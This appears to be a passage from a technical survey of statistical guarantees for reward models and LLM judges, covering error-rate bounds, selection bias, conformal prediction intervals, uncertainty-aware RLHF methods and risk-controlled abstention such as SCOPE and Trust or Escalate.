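Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 evaluations of each size for each accuracy, 80,000 in total. Intervals based on the normal approximation had 92.5% coverage at 100 questions and fell further short of their stated confidence at the smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results to estimate their variability, also fell short, as did intervals for the difference between two models' accuracies.

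These figures average over all accuracies, but the failure is worse for a good reward model. A model with a true error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 pairs. The interval then has zero width and an upper bound of zero, so a bound that should fail 5% of the time fails at least 13% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice and recommend the Wilson interval (a corrected normal approximation) or a Bayesian interval. Both came close to the stated confidence in their simulations, so they suit error bars on a leaderboard, but a certificate has to hold whatever the model's actual error rate is. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound after 29 pairs with no errors is 8.5%. If the true rate is 9%, such a sample occurs 6.5% of the time, so the Wilson bound falls below the true rate more often than the allowed 5%. Clopper–Pearson gives a higher bound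 of 9.8% for the same sample because it keeps the chance of such a failure at or below 5% for every possible error rate.

### Choosing a model on the certification sample

All of these bounds assume that the reward model does not depend on the certification sample. Suppose a developer trains 100 reward models that each misrank 10% of pairs, and that they make their mistakes independently. On a shared sample of 1,000 pairs, the best model will typically show about 77 errors. The Clopper–Pearson bound for 77 errors is 9.2%, below the true rate of 10%. The bound for the best model will be too low over 99% of the time, although it would be too low less than 5% of the time for any one model chosen in advance.

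Reward models often misrank the same pairs, which makes the winner's advantage smaller, but the developer does not know by how much. A union bound holds however much the errors overlap. As with groups, it divides δ by the number of models M, and the developer can then pick any model and keep its bound. Maurer and Pontil give the resulting Hoeffding margin as √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, the margin grows from 3.9 percentage points for one model to 6.2 for 100 models. With Clopper–Pearson, the bound for a winner with 100 errors rises from 11.7% to 13.5%. The same correction works for a search over thresholds within one model.

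Alternatively, the developer could split the sample, picking the best-scoring model on 500 pairs and certifying it on the other 500. If that model makes 50 errors on the second half, its bound is 12.5%, a percentage point lower than with the union bound. But choosing on fewer pairs makes the developer more likely to pick a slightly worse model. Splitting becomes more attractive as the number of candidates grows, because the bound from the second half needs no correction for that number.

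### Repeated tests during development

Developers usually test a version, change the training data and test again, rather than comparing a list of finished models once. Seldin stresses that an estimate is biased if the test results influenced the choice of model, even if the data is called a "test set". The bias depends on how much information about the sample reached the people building the next version.

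Suppose a team tests up to ten versions on the same 1,000 pairs, learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. The team reaches version seven only if the first six failed, so the results could not have led to a different version seven. The same reasoning applies to every version, so only ten models are possible, and a union bound over those ten gives a Hoeffding margin of 5.1 percentage points.

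If the team instead learns whether each version beat the previous one and continues either way, each answer can affect which model they build next. Ten rounds of yes-or-no answers allow up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different models, and the margin grows to 7.0 points. If the developers read the misranked pairs and write training examples to fix them, there are too many possible models for a union bound to be useful. They then need fresh pairs, ideally ones that nobody on the team can see until the model is final.

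Adding labels after seeing the results causes a similar problem, even with a fixed model. A developer might plan to certify a 10% error rate with 29 pairs, find one error, and label 17 more to reach the 46 pairs required when there is one error. If the true error rate is 10%, this second attempt raises the chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%.

Betting bounds allow a developer to stop at any time, since Ville's inequality applies to the wealth at every step. To certify 10% when the expected rate is 5%, the gambler can multiply the wealth by 1.056 for each correct verdict and halve it for each error. The developer keeps labelling until the wealth reaches 20. If the true rate is 5%, this takes about 180 pairs on average, nearly the same as the 179 that give Clopper–Pearson an 80% chance of passing. With betting, an unlucky start only means more labelling, but a perfect record takes 56 pairs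 to pass instead of 29.

### What a passed bound lets a developer write

For 100 errors in 1,000 pairs, the developer could write:

"We froze version 3 of the reward model and then drew 1,000 preference pairs independently from our March traffic, with one label per pair from our usual annotators. The model disagreed with the label on 100 pairs, counting ties as errors. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its disagreement rate is 11.7% for pairs and labels from this source. This method gives a bound below the true rate in at most 5% of samples."

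A statement of the bound must name the model version, the source of the pairs and the annotators, because changing any of them changes the quantity that the bound describes. If the developer selected version 3 on the same pairs, the statement must also give the number of candidates and use the corrected bound.

The developer cannot claim that at most 11.7% of the next 1,000 pairs will be wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 11.7%, about half of all future batches of that size would exceed it. A bound above the target also doesn't show that the model misses the target. With a target of 10%, this model can't be certified, but the matching 95% lower bound is 8.5%, so its true error rate could be above or below 10%.

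Even when each bound has only a 5% failure rate, far more than 5% of published certificates can be false. Suppose a company tests 100 reward models, each on its own fresh sample, and all of them have true error rates just above 10%. Up to about five will pass a 10% target by luck. If the company publishes only those passes, every published certificate is false, even though the company computed each bound correctly. Readers can detect this only if the company also reports the models that did not pass.

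## Intervals around reward scores from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each new response an interval that contains the human rating at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The interval shows how far off the reward model's score for that response might be, whereas a bound on the error rate only describes the model's record over many cases.

### Split conformal prediction with ten ratings

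Split conformal prediction starts with a model that the developer has trained on other data. The developer then chooses a nonconformity score, a function that measures how badly a prediction fits a label. For ratings, the usual choice is the absolute error.

Suppose a reward model predicts ratings from 1 to 5, and people have rated ten calibration responses:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
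|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Human rating | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Absolute error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

For a coverage of 1 − α, the developer sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 80% coverage, k is 8.8 rounded up to 9, and the ninth smallest error is 1.2. The interval for a new response is its predicted rating plus or minus 1.2. A response with a predicted rating of 3.6 gets an interval from 2.4 to 4.8, which contains the ratings 3 and 4.

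For 90% coverage, k is 10, so the margin is the largest error, 1.9, and the interval for the same response runs from 1.7 to the top of the scale. For 95% coverage, k is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the method returns the whole scale. A developer needs at least 19 calibration ratings to get a narrower interval at 95%.

### Why the rank determines the coverage

The proof needs only exchangeability. Imagine that a person also rates the new response, which gives eleven errors in total. If no two errors are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 11. The 80% interval contains the new rating exactly when the new error is no larger than the ninth smallest calibration error, which means that it has a rank of 9 or less among all eleven. The probability of this is 9/11, or 81.8%. In general,

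P(the interval contains the new rating) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1), so the excess is small when n is large.

The n + 1 in the formula matters in small samples. A developer who took the plain 90th percentile of the ten errors would choose the ninth smallest and get 81.8% coverage instead of 90%.

The proof does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. But as with the error-rate bounds, the developer must fix the model and the nonconformity score without using the calibration set, or the intervals will usually be too narrow.

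### Coverage for one calibration set

The 81.8% is an average over calibration sets. If the ten responses in a set happen to be easy to rate, their errors are small, and the resulting intervals will miss more often than intended.

When the draws are independent and the errors are continuous, the coverage that a random calibration set produces follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This is because each calibration error has a percentile in the distribution of the model's errors, and these n percentiles are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage equals the k-th smallest percentile, which has this Beta distribution.

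Angelopoulos and colleagues give the variance of coverage across calibration sets as α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. Coverage falls below 85% for 5.5% of calibration sets of 100 cases and for fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 1,000 cases.

A developer who wants a high-probability guarantee can use a higher rank. With 100 cases and a 90% target, the standard rank is 91. At rank 95, 5.8% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and at rank 96 only 2.4% do. Bian and Barber describe a simpler approach, which lowers α by the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from Vovk's result. With 100 cases and δ = 5%, that margin is 12.2 percentage points, which is more than α = 10%, so this approach cannot give an informative interval here.

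Coverage measured on a test set varies even more, because the test set is also a limited sample. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), this coverage follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 100 calibration cases and 100 test cases, its standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points.

### Coverage without information

For a preference pair with responses A and B, conformal prediction produces a set of responses that a person might prefer. The set {A, B} always contains the recorded preference, so a weak reward model can reach any coverage target by returning both responses often enough.

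Suppose a reward model ranks 60% of pairs correctly, and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. A developer uses 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference as the nonconformity score. To reach 90% coverage, the method returns {A, B} for about 75% of pairs and a single response for the other 25%. The single responses are wrong 40% of the time, so the method misses the recorded preference in 10% of all pairs. Coverage is therefore 90%, but the single responses are no more reliable than the model's original rankings. Limiting the errors among single responses requires risk control, which can bound losses other than a missed label.

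A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly could reach the same coverage with one response in every set. We can therefore tell the two models apart by the average size of their sets but not by their coverage.

For ratings, a developer should report the average width of the intervals along with their coverage, because on a scale from 1 to 5, an interval of width 4 contains every rating and is uninformative. A narrow interval can also be uninformative. If people give 90% of all responses a 4 or a 5, the interval from 4 to 5 has 90% coverage without any reward model. The developer should therefore also report the width of an interval that ignores the model.

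### Intervals that vary in width

The plus-or-minus interval is equally wide for every response, although some responses are much harder to rate than others. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) solves this by training a model to predict a low and a high quantile of the rating, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Call these l(x) and u(x) for an input x with rating y. The nonconformity score is

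s(x, y) = max(l(x) − y, y − u(x)).

This score is the distance from the rating to the predicted range, and it is negative when the rating lies inside. The developer takes the score at rank k, called Q, and uses the interval from l(x) − Q to u(x) + Q. With Q = 0.3, predicted quantiles of 3.5 and 4.5 become an interval from 3.2 to 4.8, and quantiles of 2.0 and 4.5 become an interval from 1.7 to 4.8. If the predicted ranges were too wide, Q is negative and the intervals shrink.

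The rank argument applies without changes, so 90% coverage is again guaranteed only on average over all responses, not among those with narrow intervals or within any other group. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, found that this method typically gave tighter intervals than a closely related one.

### Training a policy with interval widths

Developers can use interval widths to make a policy learn less from uncertain scores. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, UARM, in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model outputs quantiles of the human rating instead of one number, and the median is used as the reward. Eleven quantiles, for example, divide the ratings into ten bins, each with a predicted probability of 10%.

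To calibrate, UARM finds the narrowest single bin for each rated response, then the narrowest run of two neighbouring bins, and so on. The response's nonconformity score is the smallest number of bins whose narrowest run contains the rating. If the score at rank k is 8, the interval for each new response is its narrowest run of eight bins, which might span half a point for one response and two points for another.

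UARM then changes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. GRPO calculates an advantage for each response, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to produce similar responses. UARM uses

Aᵢ = [σ_s² / (σ_s² + σᵢ²)] × (rᵢ − μ)/σ_s,

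where rᵢ is the score of response i and μ is the group's mean score. The noise variance σᵢ² comes from the interval's width, and σ_s² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance, with a small constant to keep it positive. A wide interval makes σᵢ² large and moves the advantage towards zero. For 90% intervals, Pan and colleagues calculate σᵢ as the width divided by 1.645. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so this doubles the noise estimate and discounts wide intervals more than the normal model implies.

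Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A wordy response scores 20.0, a good short one scores 8.0, and the group's mean is 9.0. Under GRPO, the wordy response has an advantage of +1.66 and the good one has −0.15. If the wordy response has a wide interval, UARM will shrink its advantage. But UARM keeps the same mean and only multiplies advantages by positive factors, so the good response's advantage stays negative.

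Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Range-GRPO* that this kind of reweighting can never change the sign of an advantage. Their method can change the sign, because it compares responses in pairs, using the midpoints of their intervals, and gives less weight to pairs with wide intervals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 1,024 labelled maths prompts and 1,024 unlabelled prompts from other subjects. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on maths tests and 56.6% on other tests, compared with 39.1% and 50.0% for their implementation of UARM. TraPO, a simpler method that does not use reward intervals, also scored higher than UARM, at 40.6% and 52.9%.

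### What the UARM theorems cover

Pan and colleagues prove two coverage theorems, one much stronger than the other. The finite-sample theorem holds for a calibration set of any size. If the calibration set and a new response from the policy are exchangeable, the interval contains the human rating with probability at least 1 − α, on average.

The conditional theorem concerns coverage for individual inputs, which UARM needs to treat a wide interval as a sign that a particular score is unreliable. The theorem is asymptotic, so it shows that coverage approaches at least 1 − α for nearly all inputs as the calibration set grows, but gives no usable bound for a calibration set of 1,000. It also assumes independent draws, predicted quantiles that converge to the true ones, and a single peak in the distribution of ratings for each input.

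The finite-sample theorem is not guaranteed to apply during training. Pan and colleagues set aside 20% of each dataset's training split for calibration, and the theorem assumes that the policy's new responses are exchangeable with this data. But the distribution of those responses changes as the policy learns. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals less reliable.

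The proof of the finite-sample theorem also assumes, though the theorem's statement does not mention it, that the narrowest run of m bins lies inside the narrowest run of m + 1 bins. Suppose four bins have widths of 1, 5, 1.2 and 1.2. The narrowest single bin is the leftmost one, but the narrowest pair is the two on the right. A rating in the leftmost bin therefore has a nonconformity score of 1 but falls outside the two-bin interval. Pan and colleagues rule this out by assuming a single peak, but they list that assumption only for the conditional theorem. A developer could avoid the problem by starting from one bin and always extending the interval outwards.

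The experiments test whether narrow intervals identify accurate scores. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, UARM's average absolute error was 0.423 on the half of the test responses with the least uncertainty. An ordinary reward model had an average error of 0.595 on a random half, and the best competing method reached 0.458. UARM also had the lowest errors on the other two datasets. Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better policies in the abstract, but they report no results for trained policies. They also do not report the coverage or width of their intervals.

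### Success probabilities for unfinished solutions

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a mathematical proof, before the solution is complete. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that the language model will reach a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this interpretation by letting language models continue each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. The scores were often too high, particularly for weaker language models and harder problems.

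Overestimates do not matter if they preserve the ranking of solutions and a system only uses the scores to pick the best one. They do matter when the system uses the scores to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 95%, this is 5 attempts when p is 50% and 29 when p is 10%. If the process reward model gives 50% when the truth is 10%, the system makes 5 attempts and has only a 41% chance of at least one correct answer. It must then still recognise the correct answer among the others.

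Park and colleagues replace the model's final layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. They use a low quantile to set the number of attempts, so the system errs towards making too many. In their experiments, this saved computation and maintained accuracy.

Quantile regression alone has no finite-sample coverage guarantee, so the true success rate could fall below the predicted 10th percentile for far more than 10% of new problems. A developer could correct the prediction with the conformal step from conformalized quantile regression, using only the lower end of the interval. The calibration set should contain one partial solution per problem, because several from the same problem would not be exchangeable with one from a new problem. The guarantee would apply to the measured success rate rather than to p. With ten continuations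 and p = 10%, for example, the measured rate is zero 35% of the time.

### Intervals for LLM judges

An LLM judge can give a rating of 4 without indicating how far a human rating might be from it. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the judge's output into an interval. They record the log-probability the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 and use these five numbers to predict the human rating. They apply nine conformal methods to three judges, with 90% target coverage. They use half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and average the results over 30 random splits.

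The table gives the average width and coverage for three methods, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries with human ratings for several qualities, and CosmosQA has about 200 rated examples of reasoning. CHR and R2CCP estimate a full distribution of ratings and build an interval from it.

| Method | SummEval, consistency | SummEval, coherence | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
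| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.15 wide, 94.2% | 2.87 wide, 93.2% | 3.53 wide, 95.3% |
| R2CCP | 0.69 wide, 90.9% | 2.62 wide, 89.6% | 2.96 wide, 85.9% |
| CHR | 0.67 wide, 89.0% | 2.41 wide, 83.0% | 2.54 wide, 73.1% |

The intervals for consistency are narrow enough to be useful. On CosmosQA, conformalized quantile regression exceeds the coverage target, but its average interval spans 88% of the scale, so it rules out few scores.

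CHR's coverage on CosmosQA averages only 73.1%, although the theorem guarantees at least 90% on average. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets are too small for good calibration, but a small calibration set makes coverage vary more between splits without lowering its average. With about 100 calibration and 100 test examples, the average over 30 random splits should have a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. More likely, some part of the procedure departs from split conformal prediction, for example by fitting a predictor and calibrating it on the same examples.

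Sheng and colleagues improve coverage by moving each interval's endpoints to nearby possible ratings. This often helps when an interval ends just short of the true rating. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, this adjustment raised one method's coverage on the reasoning dataset e-SNLI from 86.0% to 95.5% without changing the average width. CHR's coverage on CosmosQA rose only to 82.5%.

They also compare R2CCP with intervals centred on the rating of one randomly chosen human annotator, and conclude that R2CCP consistently matches or beats this baseline. For coherence on SummEval, however, the human baseline had narrower intervals than R2CCP with GPT-4o mini (2.00 points against 2.65) and higher coverage (95.6% against 89.9%). The comparison favours the human baseline because the annotator's rating makes up a third of the average that the interval has to contain.

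The midpoint of an interval can be a better estimate of the human rating than the judge's score. Using the midpoint reduced GPT-4o mini's average absolute error on summary fluency from 1.98 to 0.49. Much of this gain probably comes from fitting the prediction to human ratings, which corrects a judge that is consistently too harsh or too generous. Rank correlation with human ratings improved much less, from 0.22 to 0.34.

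All of these results use calibration and test examples from the same dataset. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on SummEval and tested on DialSumm, a dataset of dialogue summaries, coverage for GPT-4o mini's consistency scores fell to 18%. The average interval was only 0.54 points wide, so a user who looked only at the width would have thought the judge very reliable.

### Combining several judges

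*Robust Conformal Consensus* extends the approach to several judges. It takes weighted averages of the lower ends and of the upper ends of their intervals. Averaging does not preserve coverage, so the method sets aside 10% of the data to recalibrate the combined interval. It measures how far each human rating lies outside the interval and widens both ends by the value at rank k, as in conformalized quantile regression. If the weights are fixed in advance, then by the rank argument, coverage is at least 90% on average, even if the individual judges' intervals are poor.

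The published results do not match this guarantee. With CHR on e-SNLI, the combined interval has 71.4% coverage, close to the 71.3% average of the three single judges (72.2%, 72.0% and 69.7%). Most of the other combined coverages are also close to the three judges' average. Recalibration should have raised the low combined coverages to about 90%.

The paper's description of the method uses the plain 90th percentile, while its proof uses the correct rank, but using the wrong rank would not explain the gap. With about 20 recalibration examples, the plain percentile would still give average coverage of at least 85.7%. The single-judge figures are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, although the new paper describes calibrating each judge on 40% of the data instead of 50%. The theorem is sound, but these experiments provide no evidence that the recalibration works as described, or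 that several judges give better intervals than one.

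## Accepting only verdicts whose error rate is controlled

A developer can limit the errors among the verdicts it acts on by accepting a verdict only if the reward model's confidence reaches a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. Confidence can be the gap between two scores, as in the earlier example, or the probability that an LLM judge assigns to its answer. Risk control means using calibration data to choose the threshold so that the rule's risk is provably at most α.

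The risk can be either the share of all pairs that receive an accepted but wrong verdict, or the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If a system accepts 500 of 1,000 verdicts and 40 of those 500 are wrong, the first rate is 4% and the second is 8%. The first rate is much easier to control because it never increases as the threshold rises.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. Let Lᵢ(t) be the loss on calibration case i at threshold t. Here it is 1 if the system accepts a wrong verdict and 0 otherwise. The method uses the smallest threshold t for which

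[L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1]/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the largest loss the next case could have. With 1,000 calibration pairs and α = 5%, the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which the system accepts at most 49 wrong verdicts.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a short proof. Let t* be the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α, which the developer could find only by knowing the next case's label. All n + 1 cases have the same influence on t*, so by exchangeability the next case's expected loss at t* is at most α. The threshold t that the developer uses is at least as high as t*, because it is calculated with the next case's loss set to the largest possible value. If the loss never increases with the threshold, the next case's loss at t is no larger than at t*, so its expectation is also at most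 α.

The last step requires a monotone loss, which here means that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any case. Without this property, conformal risk control can fail badly.

### High-probability guarantees

Risk-controlling prediction sets, a method from 2021, also need a monotone loss but give a high-probability guarantee. The developer computes an upper bound on the risk at each threshold, for example with Clopper–Pearson, then starts at the highest threshold and moves down for as long as the bound stays at or below α. The bounds do not all have to hold at once, because the risk can only grow as the threshold falls. The method can therefore reach an unsafe threshold only by passing the point where the true risk crosses α, and the bound at that point is too low with probability at most δ.

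With 1,000 pairs and α = δ = 5%, this method allows 38 wrong verdicts, compared with 49 for conformal risk control. It allows fewer because its guarantee holds for most calibration sets, not just on average.

Learn-then-Test gives the same kind of guarantee without requiring the loss to be monotone. For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that its risk is above α, and may use the threshold if the test rejects that hypothesis. With a union bound over m thresholds, each test must use the stricter level δ/m.

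Fixed-sequence testing avoids that drawback. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration labels, usually from most to least cautious, and tests each one at the full level δ until a test fails. The developer then uses the last threshold that passed. Suppose three thresholds accept 200, 400 and 600 calibration verdicts, with 9, 27 and 52 errors among them. For a target error rate of 10% among accepted verdicts and δ = 5%, the exact binomial test allows at most 12, 29 and 47 errors. The third threshold fails, so the developer uses the second, which accepted 400 verdicts.

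This procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the earliest unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee holds even if the risk does not rise steadily along the sequence, but if the risk rises and then falls, the procedure may stop too early and accept fewer verdicts than it could. In this example, the starting threshold must accept at least 29 verdicts to be able to pass, so the developer should choose it using other data.

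People often confuse the two kinds of guarantee. Kotte uses the name "conformal risk control" for a procedure with fixed-sequence testing and a high-probability guarantee. Other researchers say that conformal risk control's guarantee holds "with high probability", although it holds only on average. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) illustrate the difference in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*. They calibrated an object detector on 2,500 images and measured its loss on 800 others, repeating this for 3,000 random splits. With standard conformal risk control, the average loss was close to the target of 0.33, but the loss exceeded the target on about 48% of the splits, so a developer who calibrates only once would have a roughly even chance of exceeding it.

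### The error rate among accepted verdicts

Developers usually care most about the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong, which does not always fall as the confidence threshold rises. Suppose a system accepts 100 verdicts, of which 8 are wrong. If a higher threshold removes 20 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, the error rate rises from 8% to 10%. This can happen when a judge's high confidence comes from a flaw, such as a bias toward the response shown first.

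Suppose a correct accepted verdict has a loss of −α, a wrong accepted verdict has a loss of 1 − α, and an abstention has a loss of 0. The expected loss is then at most zero exactly when the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. For α = 10%, nine correct verdicts offset one wrong one. Raising the threshold can remove correct or wrong verdicts, so this loss is not monotone either.

### SCOPE

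In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) apply this idea to LLM judges that compare two responses. They show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities it assigns to each response. If the judge gives a response 95% when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the average is 70%. Confidence is higher the further the average is from 50%, so verdicts from a judge that merely prefers the first position get low confidence.

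SCOPE then uses the lowest confidence threshold at which

(number of wrong accepted verdicts + 1)/(number of accepted verdicts) ≤ α

on the calibration set. With α = 10%, ten accepted verdicts without an error satisfy the rule, as do 20 with one error or 30 with two. If no threshold satisfies it, the system abstains on everything. Badshah and colleagues state a theorem that, under exchangeability, the average error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. They define this rate as the expected number of wrong accepted verdicts divided by the expected number of accepted verdicts.

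The SCOPE experiments tested four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks, using 2,000 pairs from each and 1,000 random splits into equal calibration and test sets. Without abstention, the judges were wrong on 12% to 27% of pairs. With SCOPE set to a 10% error target, the average error was 9.7% to 9.9% in every case. The share of accepted pairs ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, to 98% for a 32-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench.

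Random mistakes in the calibration labels made the rule more cautious. For the largest judge on MT-Bench, flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of pairs accepted from 55% to 15% and the error rate on clean labels from 9.9% to 5.3%. With 10% of the labels flipped, the rule accepted 2% of pairs. Mistakes that the judge and the annotators share would make the rule less cautious.

### A counterexample to the theorem

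Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Then 15% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong at any threshold, so the only way to meet a 10% target is to accept nothing.

SCOPE will sometimes accept verdicts anyway. Its rule holds if the ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct, which happens with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The rule can also hold later, for example with one error among the 20 most confident verdicts. With a large calibration set, the chance that SCOPE accepts anything is about 37%. Each new verdict it accepts still has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the error rate in the theorem is 15%, not 10%.

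All the pairs in this example are independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes only exchangeability, so the theorem as stated is false. The mistake is in a step that replaces the new pair's expected loss with the average loss over all n + 1 pairs at the chosen threshold. That would be correct if all n + 1 pairs had the same influence on the threshold, but the new pair has none. SCOPE chooses a threshold at which the calibration pairs have few errors, so their error rate there tends to be lower than the error rate on new pairs. The proof of conformal risk control avoids this problem by assuming that the loss is monotone in the threshold, which does not hold here.

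The problem could easily have gone unnoticed in the experiments. They appear to count a split with no accepted verdicts as having no errors, since the results list an error rate of 0.000 next to an accepted share of 0.000. Under this convention, the judge in the counterexample would have an average error rate of about 0.37 × 15% = 5.6%, well below the target.

The judges that Badshah and colleagues tested have informative confidence scores, and SCOPE usually accepted hundreds of their verdicts. A lucky run at the top of the ranking matters little under those conditions, and the results suggest that the average error is close to the target. But the results cover only those judges and benchmarks, and SCOPE does not give a developer with a new judge a distribution-free guarantee.

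### Repairing the guarantee

Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with stability. An algorithm for choosing thresholds is stable if adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the loss. He measures this by comparing the loss on a case when the threshold is chosen without that case to the loss when the threshold is chosen using all n + 1 cases. If the average difference is at most β, the expected loss is at most α + β.

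To apply this to accepted verdicts, he gives a wrong accepted verdict a loss of 1, a correct one a loss of 0 and an abstention a loss of α. The stability result then implies

error rate among accepted verdicts ≤ α + β/p,

where p is the average share of verdicts that the system accepts. His published corollary leaves out the division by p, but this matters when the system accepts little. If p is 1%, a β of only 0.05 percentage points allows an error rate 5 points above the target, which is the size of the violation in the counterexample.

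In a test on image classification with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% after he lowered the permitted error by β. However, he estimates β by resampling the calibration data and notes that this estimate has no proven guarantee, so the correction is useful but does not provide a finite-sample certificate.

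Aldirawi and colleagues instead limit the number of thresholds. They analyse an example in which every threshold but the last is unsafe. Suppose 50 thresholds each have a loss of 1 on 15% of cases, independently of one another, and the last has no loss. With α = 10% and 100 calibration cases, conformal risk control picks an unsafe threshold about 94% of the time, so the expected loss is 14.1%. With 1,000 cases, it picks an unsafe threshold for fewer than one in a thousand calibration sets.

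For m thresholds and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))),

provided that the cases are independent and the last threshold has an expected loss of at most α. For 100 thresholds, this excess is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. They also prove that no bound for this selection rule can shrink faster than √(ln(m)/n) in general.

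The excess is again in the loss, so we must divide it by p to bound the error among accepted verdicts. If the system accepts half of all pairs, the 5.6 points become 11.3, and the guaranteed bound for a 10% target is about 21%. Aldirawi and colleagues remove the excess by setting a lower target, but this requires a fallback whose expected loss is below that target. Abstaining on everything does not qualify because its loss is exactly α.

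Learn-then-Test avoids these difficulties because it directly tests the error rate among accepted verdicts. At a fixed threshold, each accepted calibration verdict is wrong with probability equal to that rate, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution and the exact bound for a fixed reward model applies. In the counterexample, a threshold that accepts 29 calibration verdicts passes the test only if all 29 are correct, which happens 0.9% of the time. With fixed-sequence testing, the chance of accepting anything is at most 5%, compared with about 37% for SCOPE.

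### How much a system must abstain

No choice of threshold can make a weak judge accurate without abstaining. Let μ be the judge's error rate on all pairs and p the share that the system accepts. At most a share α of the accepted verdicts may be wrong. Even if every verdict that the system declines to use would have been wrong,

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Solving for the share of abstentions gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

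A judge with a 25% error rate and a 10% target must abstain on at least (0.25 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 16.7% of pairs. More calibration data cannot lower this minimum. For graded losses that never exceed a known value M, Kotte replaces the 1 in the denominator with M, which raises the minimum when M is below 1.

Actual systems abstain far more often than this floor, because they reach it only if their least confident verdicts are all wrong. In the SCOPE experiments on MT-Bench, the smallest judge had an error rate of 26.2% with both orders averaged. Its floor at a 10% target was 18%, but it abstained on 75% of pairs. The largest judge had an error rate of 23.3% and a floor of 15%, and abstained on 46%. The two judges were almost equally accurate, but the larger one's confidence scores better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer whose judge abstains often may therefore gain more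 from better confidence scores than from a tighter bound.

The floor helps explain why even the best bound certified only 11% of the 716 configurations in Kotte's study at targets of 20% or lower. None of them used a language model as a judge. With a 10% target, the average floor was 40% for extracting names, 58% for factual questions and 36% for multiple-choice questions. Relaxing the target to 40% allowed certification in only 28%, 13% and 19% of cases, respectively. Combining several confidence scores did not certify any configuration that a single score could not.

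The certificates that did pass were reliable. Over five random splits, each bound certified only one rule that exceeded its target on the test data, out of 261 certificates for Hoeffding, 361 for empirical Bernstein and 409 for betting.

### Methods for LLM judges

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) applies fixed-sequence testing with Clopper–Pearson bounds to judges that compare two responses. To measure confidence, it prompts the judge several times with different examples of human annotations and checks how often the answers agree. When a judge abstains, the pair goes to a stronger and more expensive judge.

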